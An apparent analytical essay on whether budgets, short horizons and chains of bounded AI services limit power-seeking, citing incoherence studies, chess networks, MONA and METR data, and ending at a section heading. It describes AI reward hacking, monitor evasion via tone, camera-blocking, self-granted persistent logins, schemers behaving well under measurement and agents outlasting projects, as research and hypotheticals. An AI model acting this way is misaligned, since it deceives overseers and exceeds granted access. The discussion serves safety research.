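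To carry out a long plan, an agent has to keep working toward the same thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error incoherence". A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

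Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety. In the software tasks, each attempt ended after 250 messages or an hour. Across these tests, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions could explain this, since models tend to reason longer about them. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think a larger budget may give a model more opportunity to notice and correct its mistakes. Averaging o4-mini's answers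 in groups of up to 32 also reduced the variance in proportion to the size of the group. Agents can rarely do this, because they usually can't repeat an action and average the results.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. If the same were true of powerful agents, their long power-seeking plans would often fail. But this was a toy problem. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on the easy ones and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear.

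Error incoherence is easy to misread because, on a single pass-or-fail test, it equals the pass rate. A model that passes nine times in ten scores 90%, while one that always fails scores zero. RobertM makes a similar objection in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A model with very little variance and even less bias would count as highly incoherent but would hardly ever fail, and we couldn't tell from the score whether it was pursuing goals that conflict with ours. He accepts that incoherence increased with task length but objects to the conclusions about larger models and superintelligence. Another reader pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

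A reply on the researchers' behalf conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They had studied only whether a model's errors were consistent across attempts. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the comparison between shorter and longer attempts. A long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the questions themselves might explain why answers vary more after longer reasoning.

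Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, argued that the method covers a model that schemes against its developers, because such a model would consistently cause an outcome they don't want, which counts as bias. But RobertM, answering a different commenter, wrote that schemers look friendly while someone is measuring them. That objection is convincing for tests like these, because a schemer would have good reason to give the right answer.

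This evidence is also limited because Hägele and colleagues compare separate attempts, whereas a long plan to gain power depends on consistency within one attempt. An agent could adopt a different aim in each attempt and pursue it steadily, and this variation would make it more likely that some attempt followed an unusual plan.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes, small networks trained to predict an agent's coming actions from its internal activity during a single attempt. The best probe predicted the next action correctly 66.5% of the time from activity after the agent had reasoned, compared with 41.5% from activity before. For sequences of five or more actions, predictions from the earlier activity were more accurate, though the probe got only 7.3% of the five-action sequences right. Reasoning seems to have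 focused this agent more on its next move than on a distant plan. This gives Drexler some support, although the agent may have had a plan that the probe failed to find.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning changes the preferences models express. On questions about being unplugged and replaced, Claude Sonnet 4 gave answers that accepted being turned off 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with much more. For o3, the figure rose from 72% to 76%, while DeepSeek's R1 stayed at about 71% to 72%. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. These results are weak evidence about what any of the models would do, because they come from multiple-choice answers about a hypothetical situation and Sonnet 4's responses often questioned whether its stated preference was real. But they do show that a model's answers with a small reasoning budget may not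 predict its answers with a larger one.

### Which plans a small budget excludes

A small planning budget works best against plans that are long and unfamiliar and that show no progress until the end. An original scheme for gaining control of an industry would probably fit that description, and Drexler's remark about daydreaming of world domination is most convincing for such schemes. A small budget protects much less against asking for more time, using a password left in a file, starting extra copies of a program or disabling a timer. These plans are short and widely described. They are also quick enough to be worthwhile in a task that lasts a few hours, so a deadline and a small planning budget fail against many of the same plans.

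The budget also has to be large enough for the work. A translation system does not need to plan actions in the world, but an agent that repairs software has to search through files, form hypotheses and recover from failed attempts. It can use the same abilities to get around an access restriction that is blocking the repair. Drexler claims that optimization reduces off-task search, but that would not prevent this, because the search is part of the task.

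Operators can make power-seeking plans harder to find without reducing an agent's computing budget. If the agent has ten choices at each step, removing a password or a tool so that a plan takes three more steps means that finding it by blind search requires a thousand times as much computation. Cutting the computing budget to a thousandth would make the plan equally hard to find this way, but it would probably also stop the agent from doing its job. Neither measure adds much difficulty if the agent learned the longer route in training and only has to recall it.

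## Does a budget at run time limit what training has already worked out?

A limit on thinking time restricts an agent that has to work out its plans afresh much more than one that learned them in training. A chess player who has memorized an opening can play its first ten moves with a few seconds on the clock, because someone worked them out earlier. Drexler's budgets apply at run time, and developers can use far more computation on training than any run uses.

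### Paying for the search in advance

Suppose a delivery company plans a route every morning. Call the day's addresses c, a possible route x, and its driving time f(x; c). In direct optimization, a program searches for a good route each day:

x*(c) = the x that minimizes f(x; c)

The next morning it starts again with new addresses. In amortized optimization, the company instead trains a network π on many days' addresses and chooses its parameters θ once:

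θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of f(π_θ(c); c) over the cases c

Once trained, the network turns a list of addresses straight into a route. Amos (2022) explains in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that amortizing spreads the computation needed for searching over many problems. In one of his examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. A one-second limit would rule out solving a batch from scratch to that quality, but the network could solve 2,500 batches in that time. If training took, say, ten hours, the network would have saved that much time after about 4,500 batches.

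Many systems combine the two methods. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that uses trained networks to select which moves its search examines. The essay also describes a language model's written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization on top of what the model learned in training. A cap on tokens shortens the written reasoning but does not change the model's parameters.

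Conjecture argues that direct optimizers and amortized systems are dangerous in different ways. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do things that bear no resemblance to its past behavior, so its budget is the main limit on it. An amortized system depends on its training data and on how well it generalizes from them. Conjecture expects amortized systems to be safer overall, because their behavior should stay close to what they learned. This should make them less likely to produce plans that nobody has thought of, but it also means that their safety depends on their training, which a budget at run time doesn't change.

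### Chess without search

Chess programs have traditionally relied on search, so they can be used to measure how much search training can replace. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games that people had played online and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds each, the estimates would take 8,864 days, or about 24 years, if run one after another. The researchers then trained a network to predict the 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once and picks the highest-rated, without examining the opponent's replies.

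In a tournament between chess programs, the network achieved an Elo rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to win about 91% of the points. The network also solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

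Ruoss and colleagues also tested two programs that normally search, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an engine built on the same approach. Both have a network that suggests moves and one that estimates who is winning.

| Program | Suggesting moves, no search | Judging positions, no search | With 400 simulated continuations per move |
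|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search still helps. Without it, each program's expected score against its full version is only 6% or 7%, even with the better of its two networks. Yet Leela without search comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with it, so the two would play an almost even match. The researchers warn that the programs differ in training and in the information they receive, so such comparisons are rough. Still, a rule that banned search would have kept AlphaZero well below its full strength, while a later network could comply with the rule and nearly reach that strength.

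In online blitz games against people, the network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2,895, which they call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this label goes too far because online ratings run well above those from in-person games, and nobody has tested these networks at the slower pace of classical chess. They started from a stronger network that Leela's developers trained. About two thousand further steps of self-play training raised the share of forced checkmates in four moves that it solved from 77% to 81%, while the computation per move stayed at a single pass through the network. They also cite evidence that networks of this kind learn to look ahead inside that single pass, so a system that does no visible search may still do some.

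Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on 10 million batches of 4,096 examples, or about 41 billion ratings of a move. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the network needs about 1,200 ratings to make 40 moves in a game. If each training example takes three times as much computation as a rating during play, because training also adjusts the parameters, then training used roughly as much computation as 100 million games. This excludes Stockfish's 24 years of computation. An operator who allowed the network only enough computation for one game would still get the benefit of all this earlier computation. Halving that budget would halve the number of moves the network could make, but the moves would be just as good.

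### Habits from longer episodes

Training also determines how far ahead a system's behavior reaches. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the method credits an action with the reward that follows it immediately and with later rewards in the same episode:

credit for the first action = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … up to the end of the episode

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is the discount rate. A system can learn in this way that an action that looks useless now leads to reward hundreds of steps later. It doesn't have to repeat the calculation when it takes the action.

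In the deadline model, an agent with an eight-hour task gains a great deal by spending the first hour acquiring a tenfold speedup, so training on such tasks would reward that habit. Suppose an operator then gives the agent a one-hour task. An agent that planned afresh would start work at once, because acquiring the speedup is worthwhile only if it takes less than 54 minutes. If the agent repeated its habit instead, it would spend the entire hour acquiring computers and produce nothing.

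Drexler's argument shows at most that a system has nothing to gain from seeking power in such a task, but the second agent seeks it anyway. According to Amos, a fully amortized model doesn't use its objective after training, so it can't detect when a learned behavior no longer serves that objective. The deadline affects the model's behavior only if it is part of the model's input c and training taught the model to respond to it.

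Developers can partly address this by training on tasks of many different lengths and telling the agent how long each one lasts. But agents may not learn to use that information, and the experiments with stated budgets are not encouraging.

Ngo made a version of this objection to Drexler in *Comments on CAIS*. Many researchers expect to reach superhuman AI by training agents in simulated worlds, where they interact with their surroundings fairly freely, much as humans did. Ngo argued that such agents would not be bounded in the way Drexler predicts, even if people then used them as services. He also suspected that a system that allocates many other services would need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans.

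### Incentives that no single episode contains

Short episodes don't always solve the problem, because a training process can favor behavior that raises the score only in a later episode. Suppose an agent repairs a company's servers, each day is one episode, and its score is the number of repairs, normally 100. It can spend the time of two repairs leaving itself a login that lasts until the end of the next day, which lets it make ten extra repairs that day.

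Leaving a login reduces the agent's repairs that day by two, from 100 to 98 if it has no login from the day before and from 110 to 108 if it has one. A training method that credits each day's actions only with that day's repairs will therefore teach it not to leave one. But suppose the developers try two versions of the agent for 30 days each and keep the one with the higher total. The version that never leaves a login makes 3,000 repairs. The version that always does makes 98 on the first day and 108 on each of the other 29, for a total of 3,230. The developers therefore keep the second version, which gives itself access nobody granted.

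Choosing between versions of a system can favor behavior that helps in later episodes only if something carries over from one episode to the next and the people or programs choosing compare results over more than one episode. A simulator that resets everything after each episode prevents any carryover. But the world is rarely reset each day for a deployed service, and people commonly compare products over a month's trial.

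Drexler emphasizes separating learning from use, which would stop the agent itself from learning overnight. But the agent in the example doesn't need to remember the previous day, because the login is on the server and the developers do the learning when they choose a version.

### What training doesn't teach

In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that open-ended learning, and the general abilities it produces, needn't give a system troublesome goals. Even if the process did produce an opaque and troublesome agent, developers could use its abilities to build compact systems that lack the information, skills and goals of a dangerous one. He adds that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it again from experience.

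Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to reproduce much of Stockfish's judgment without copying its search, and that network can only rate chess moves. Training improves what it rewards, sometimes at the expense of everything else. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of their network on puzzles alone, it improved more at puzzles than any other version but lost about 260 Elo points in actual games.

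Trial-and-error training is also limited because it can reward only what a system tries. In the same experiments, self-play helped the network with puzzles where it had already ranked the right move second or third, but recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Two thousand steps is a short training run, and longer training might find more. But the result fits the general point that reinforcement learning can strengthen a power-seeking strategy only if the strategy is possible in the training environment, the system tries it at least occasionally, and it raises the system's score. For example, training a translation system on sentences gives it no chance to try taking over servers.

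This protection is much weaker for agents that work with tools. Their training tasks give them files, commands and sometimes a network connection, and extra access or time would help with many of those tasks. A model first trained on human writing also starts with some idea of how people get such things. Extraction has a similar weakness, since a compact system that learns from a stronger one's examples will copy how the stronger one worked, including any use of other people's computers. Drexler himself considers systems that act flexibly in the world riskier than ones that prove theorems or design machines.

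Bounding the development project doesn't help much either. Drexler argues that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, but that bound limits how long the developers work, not what they train the system to do. In a three-month project, they could train an agent on simulations of running a company for ten years, then offer it to customers for five-minute tasks.

### Shortening the horizon in training

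If the problem comes from crediting actions with distant rewards, developers could stop doing so. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They aimed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, each necessary but not enough alone.

MONA replaces the long sum of future rewards with two terms:

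credit for the first action = r₁ + A₁

MONA trains an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's advance judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take steps that help much later, but only if the overseer can see their value. If the repair agent's developers had credited its actions with results over a whole month, ordinary training would have rewarded it for leaving logins. Under MONA, it would gain from leaving one only if the overseer approved.

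Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained in this way has an incentive to influence its current state and reward, but none to influence later ones. This follows from a causal diagram in which later rewards don't enter the objective. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests and for passing them, but not for tests that covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a better set of held-out tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

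In the second setting, the model summarized an application, leaving out one personal characteristic of the applicant, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that using the characteristic would raise the score, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at the characteristic through the tone of its summary, which the monitor missed. When the researchers changed only that characteristic, the ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely moved.

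The third setting comes closest to requiring a long plan. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first pushes another box in front of the camera, it can score twice. The second point offsets the penalty for 100 steps, so blocking the camera nearly always raises the score. An agent that looked one step ahead and relied on approval pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which brought them closer to the range where they would start blocking the camera.

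Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from data the MONA team released for a neural-network version of this task. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the agent blocked the camera 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

### Who approves, and how

These results depend on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a second, fixed model finish the task and using its result to approve or reject the first model's summary. The cheating came back, because the first model learned to steer the fixed one through the tone of the summary. The overseer has to approve a step based on whether it looks good beforehand. If the overseer rewards the agent for how things turn out, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

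In the camera experiment, the researchers calculated approval from a policy known to behave well, and nobody will have such a policy for a difficult real task. Heath, an independent researcher, instead took approval from models trained to predict whether a step would lead to intended behavior or to cheating. None of his agents returned to blocking the camera to any large extent, and the best one never did, but that agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has learned so little could avoid cheating simply because it fails at nearly everything, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath attributes the low figure to too little training.

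MONA will also generally earn less reward than ordinary training, even when it works. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that experts at first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have seen its value. They prove that MONA can match the best possible policy if the approval is perfect, and that it never does worse than the expert whose judgment supplies the approval. In January 2025, they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose cheating they expected developers to be able to detect and correct. Developers have since given agents much longer tasks and more access.

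A short training horizon leaves gaps that matter for power-seeking. MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating, so developers have to choose steps too small to do unacceptable harm. For a capable agent, those steps may have to be very small, because a single command can start a thousand copies of a program or send out a password. An agent may also stumble into a longer scheme if the first part earns approval for some other reason, although the MONA paper considers this much less dangerous than training that actively looks for such schemes.

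A short horizon in training also does not guarantee short-sighted behavior. Developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes one source of long-term plans, the rewards of reinforcement learning, but a model can still keep plans it picked up from human writing or from a character its developers gave it.

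## Can a chain of bounded services pursue an unbounded aim?

Even if developers train a system that never looks beyond its current task, someone can restart it as soon as the task ends and give the new run the notes from the old one. Readers of Drexler's report argued about such chains in 2019.

### A planner and an executor

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't simply connect a few AI services and get the general-purpose agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had published a summary of Drexler's report, answered that the long-term optimization would have to come from somewhere, and that joining bounded services doesn't supply it. He gave the example of a planner that spends an hour on a long-term task and produces a plan, and an executor that takes the unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Together they could work on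 almost anything, but Shah claimed that the pair would have no convergent instrumental goals.

Dai saw no reason why a planner with a time limit couldn't include harmful steps in its plan. If someone asked for a plan to cure cancer, the planner might spend its hour writing one that leads to human extinction, with steps for deceiving anybody who might interfere. The time limit doesn't restrict how far ahead the plan reaches. Dai allowed that designers could make the services corrigible, meaning that they accept correction, but the safety would then come mainly from corrigibility rather than from the limits.

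Shah admitted he had said the wrong thing. The instrumental goals now belonged to the plan and not to either service, which he felt was easier to deal with, although he couldn't really say why. He suggested that the problem arises only if someone tells the planner to maximize an outcome, and that it should be easier to ask for a plan that interprets a request pragmatically. He also suggested that people can inspect a plan more easily than a goal inside a system, which should make problems easier to spot and fix, and that checking plans might become standard practice if it is easy enough.

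This position is more defensible than Shah's first one, but it depends on what people do. Dai had already pointed out that someone in a hurry could drop the requirement that people can read the plans, and train the planner to write only for the executor. Dai and Shah agreed that the question was crucial, and Shah didn't think Drexler's arguments were strong enough to convince everyone.

Neither service has to misbehave in Dai's example. The planner writes the most effective plan it can for the goal somebody typed, and the executor carries out the next step. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that components are unlikely to collude, because collusion requires a shared improper goal, and a system of competitors, critics and monitors works against such a goal. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that services might conspire, but in Dai's example the critics would have to object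 to an effective plan for the goal they were given, so they would need a standard other than effectiveness.

### A thousand bounded calls

Suppose the planner writes for one hour and the executor for six minutes, both at 50 tokens a second and $10 per million tokens. One round takes 66 minutes and costs $1.98. A loop that repeats the round a thousand times takes 1,100 hours, or about 46 days, and costs $1,980, yet no call ever exceeds its limit. The total is

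total = n × (p + e)

where p is the limit on a planner call, e is the limit on an executor call and n is the number of rounds. Limiting p and e limits the total only if something also limits n. If the loop runs until a company has earned as much as it possibly can, n has no maximum.

The loop also changes which resources are worth acquiring. Suppose extra servers take two days to arrive and make the work ten times as fast. They are useless to any single call, since the longest lasts an hour. But by the deadline model, a tenfold speedup is worth acquiring in a 1,100-hour project even if getting it takes up to 990 hours, so a good plan would order the servers in the first round. A planner that is good at planning 46-day projects would include that step even if it didn't care about later rounds.

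Operators can limit a loop by setting a maximum number of rounds, an end date or a cap on total spending. An instruction to continue until the work is finished limits the loop only if the work can be finished and the system can detect when it is. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, could recount its 32 paperclips forever in separate one-hour runs.

### What passes from one run to the next

A new run of a language model starts with no record of the last one unless something outside the model keeps it. Developers can provide that continuity in several ways:

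- Memory files. The agent writes down what it has done and what it intends to do next, and the following run reads the file before it starts. A programmer who returns on Monday may want this, so that the agent doesn't repeat Friday's failed attempts.
- Task lists. Each run takes an unfinished item from a list, completes it and may add others. If a list starts with 20 items and each run completes one and adds half an item on average, the list is empty after about 40 runs. If each run adds 0.9 items, it takes about 200. If each run adds one or more, the list doesn't shrink on average.
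- Sub-agents. An agent gives part of its job to other agents, which may start with fresh budgets. If one agent starts ten helpers and each of them starts ten more, there are 111 agents. With a separate $5 cap for each, they can spend $555 in all, whereas they can spend only $5 if they share the first agent's cap.
- Scheduled restarts. Ordinary software starts the agent at a set time, such as every morning. If the operator caps each session at $5, as Avilla did, a daily session could spend $1,825 in a year.

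A chain of services can lose its original aim as one run hands over to the next. If each run rewrites the aim in its notes and preserves the meaning 99% of the time, the original aim has a 37% chance of surviving 100 handovers and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. This kind of drift disappears if every run reads the same fixed instruction, which most operators would prefer because they want the agent to keep working on its assigned task. Any flaws in the instruction would then persist as well.

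Drexler argues that lasting knowledge doesn't require a lasting self with a drive to preserve itself. But a file of notes, which has no drives, can contain an instruction for the next run to keep a backup server going. A run that follows the instruction preserves part of the system without valuing the system's survival.

### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. The more powerful a service is, the harder it is to make sure it is safe by itself, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In Shah's examples, a weak planner couldn't devise a way to deceive a regulator, but it probably couldn't devise a cure for cancer either.

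Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays would share that work. Developers could let the parts of a system learn their own division of labor, which he expects to outperform divisions that people design or can understand. But Drexler's model requires each service to have a specific, known task. Otherwise, Ngo notes, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

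Even if the services are bounded and effective, something has to choose among them and combine their results. Ngo calls this an overseer and thinks it would need a broad understanding of the world. If it were directed toward goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. It would also probably need very long episodes, because the results of a complex plan can take months to appear. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, and the dispute would then be about how well such a combination competes.

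Drexler makes an economic case for combinations in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025). He estimates that the computation needed to train a model grows with the square of its size, so training one model with 500 billion parameters would take as much computation as training 100 models with 50 billion each. A large model would then specialize in coordinating smaller ones. One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model draws on 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He acknowledges that his estimate leaves out the cost of finding experts and data for 100 specialties. Biomni also has a general language model at its center, which is roughly where Ngo expected the difficulty to be.

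Drexler acknowledges that a coordinating model "could direct enormous AI resources" while having few abilities of its own, so keeping each model small protects less than people might expect. He suggests filtering what the coordinator learns in training and limiting which outside resources it can use.

Shah also doubted that modular systems would stay competitive. He expected them to be the first to do each difficult task, then to lose to integrated systems as computing, data and model size grew. Meanwhile, people would use modular systems for still harder tasks. Drexler replied that fields such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning have few direct links, so little is lost by separating them. Broad language models have since weakened that argument, but it remains unclear whether one system should also plan, act and check its own work.

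*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a choice between agents that keep their control inside one integrated system and agents that leave more of it outside. Integration can make an agent more autonomous and robust, but less transparent and harder to steer. If that is right, an operator who keeps services separate for safety may have to accept worse performance on some jobs.

### Separating the plan from the decision

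Drexler's answer is to organize AI systems the way people already organize large projects. In 2025, Drexler called this pattern a Structured Agency Architecture. It separates four functions:

- Planning. Several models propose competing plans. A proposal commits nobody to anything, and people can discard most of them.
- Choice. People compare the plans, with help from AI systems that look for problems and trade-offs, and either choose one or ask for revisions.
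- Execution. Other systems carry out particular tasks, each with limited authority and resources.
- Assessment. Further systems observe the results, which people and planners use to revise the plan.

This clearly answers Dai. A plan may contain instrumental goals, but a person can reject the plan before an executor acts on it. An executor that tries to go beyond its task also runs into a limit on what it may do. And because the plan provides for its own revision, Drexler thinks getting the system to accept a change of plan is not a separate problem.

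The separation works only if the planner isn't trying to influence the choice. In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that an adviser optimized for the results its clients get has an incentive to manipulate their decisions, while one optimized for results *given* that the client takes a certain action does not. He warns that competition may still favor advice that appeals to people for bad reasons.

Soares had warned that a system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would carry out cancer research as a single task. It consists of experiments, modeling, funding decisions and clinical practice, and the law already requires people to oversee some of these, so oversight is part of the task. This is convincing for a drug trial, but many commercial projects have no equivalent of a trial regulator, and their operators decide how much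 oversight to have.

Drexler writes that a division of labor doesn't imply a division of competence, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. This avoids one side of Ngo's dilemma, since the services no longer have to be weak, but the planner is then as powerful as the system Ngo was worried about. Drexler relies on diverse planners and critics to catch the planner's mistakes. The simplest arrangement would be to use copies of one model for planning, advice and assessment, but then a fault from that model's training could affect all three.

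### What people have to do

The architecture assumes that people have time to choose. Drexler expects competition to push decisions that depend on speed, such as missile guidance and financial trading, toward AI control. For strategic decisions, he argues, people can keep control without falling behind, because a system that makes excellent decisions can instead offer people excellent options. Someone under time pressure could glance at the options and choose by instinct, or approve in advance a strategy that allows great flexibility in an emergency. He concludes that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

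That is probably true of their formal authority. But someone choosing by instinct among plausible options could easily miss a harmful step on the fortieth page of a plan, and a flexible strategy leaves many later choices to the systems that carry it out. People can keep the right to decide while examining less and less of what they approve.

If a person spends ten minutes reading each revised plan in the thousand-round loop, the review takes 167 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. At $50 an hour it costs $8,333, more than four times the cost of the computing, which gives the operator a financial reason to review less. If the reviewer reads one plan in twenty, they have a 5% chance of seeing a harmful step that appears in a single plan, far below the 90% that removes the gain from a tenfold speedup in the deadline model.

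Reviewers could save time by approving the first plan and then checking only changes that need more money or authority. They would notice a request for a new credit card, but they would miss a harmful step that fits within what they have already granted, such as using an approved server account to keep a copy of the agent running after the project ends.

People also have to be able to read the plans. Drexler says that plans must make sense to the systems that execute them and, "with caveats", may also make sense to people. He recommends rejecting poorly explained plans. Yet in *Orchestrating Intelligence* he expects models to stop coordinating through text and instead exchange vectors, lists of numbers that people can't read directly, though he still expects specialized components to remain comprehensible. Without a reliable translation of the vectors, a planner could pass an executor a plan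 that no person can check, and Shah's best reason to think that problems in a plan are easier to fix would no longer apply.

Finally, somebody has to be able to refuse a renewal. Drexler's executors have limited authority and resources for each task, but an operator could have the system issue the next task and budget automatically whenever the assessment finds unfinished work. People would then make only one choice, at the beginning, and the rounds would continue until the assessing system reports that the goal is complete.

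## Are the time and compute given to AI agents growing, and why?

Operators decide how many rounds such a loop may run and how much it may spend. If a longer run earns more than it costs, they have a commercial reason to raise both limits, and Drexler's critics expect them to keep doing so.

The length of the tasks AI agents can do, the time they run and the computing they use can change in different directions. Suppose a job takes an engineer eight hours. One agent might finish it in two hours, using two agent-hours of computing, while ten agents together might finish in half an hour and use five agent-hours. The task length is the same in both cases, but the ten agents run for a quarter of the time and use two and a half times as much computing. A model's ability to do longer tasks therefore doesn't show how long people let it run or how much computing they let it use.

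### Longer tasks

METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes the best-known measure of task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, with a limit on time and tokens. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

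GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests they possibly doubled every four months in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its list in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. From there, the horizon would reach 16 hours in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or around May 2026 if it doubled every four. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and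 warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The timing fits the faster rate better, though this is a rough comparison and not a fitted trend.

METR also revised the series in January 2026, re-estimating 14 of 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

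The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Unlike most jobs, its tasks have clear instructions and results that software can score. The human times are for someone new to the project, so an experienced team member might finish a two-hour task much faster.

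METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. The loop that ran for 1,100 hours therefore did a 1,100-hour task only if each round depended on the ones before. The measure also doesn't directly show how long agents run, since they are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

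### Longer runs

The best public evidence on running time covers a single product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed the agent from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months.

The longest runs got longer. The 99.9th percentile of run length, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because a rapid increase in users changed the mix of runs and because people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

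The rise was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Anthropic infers that people were letting existing models do more of the work they could already do. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

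Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It compares the longest runs, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the first figure measures how long the agent runs and the second how long the work would take a person. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in an hour, and most of the gap disappears.

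These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out unattended agents, which probably have the longest runs. They also miss growth in compute, because when an agent hands parts of a job to helpers, the run gets shorter but the total computation may rise.

### Eleven days and 64 agents

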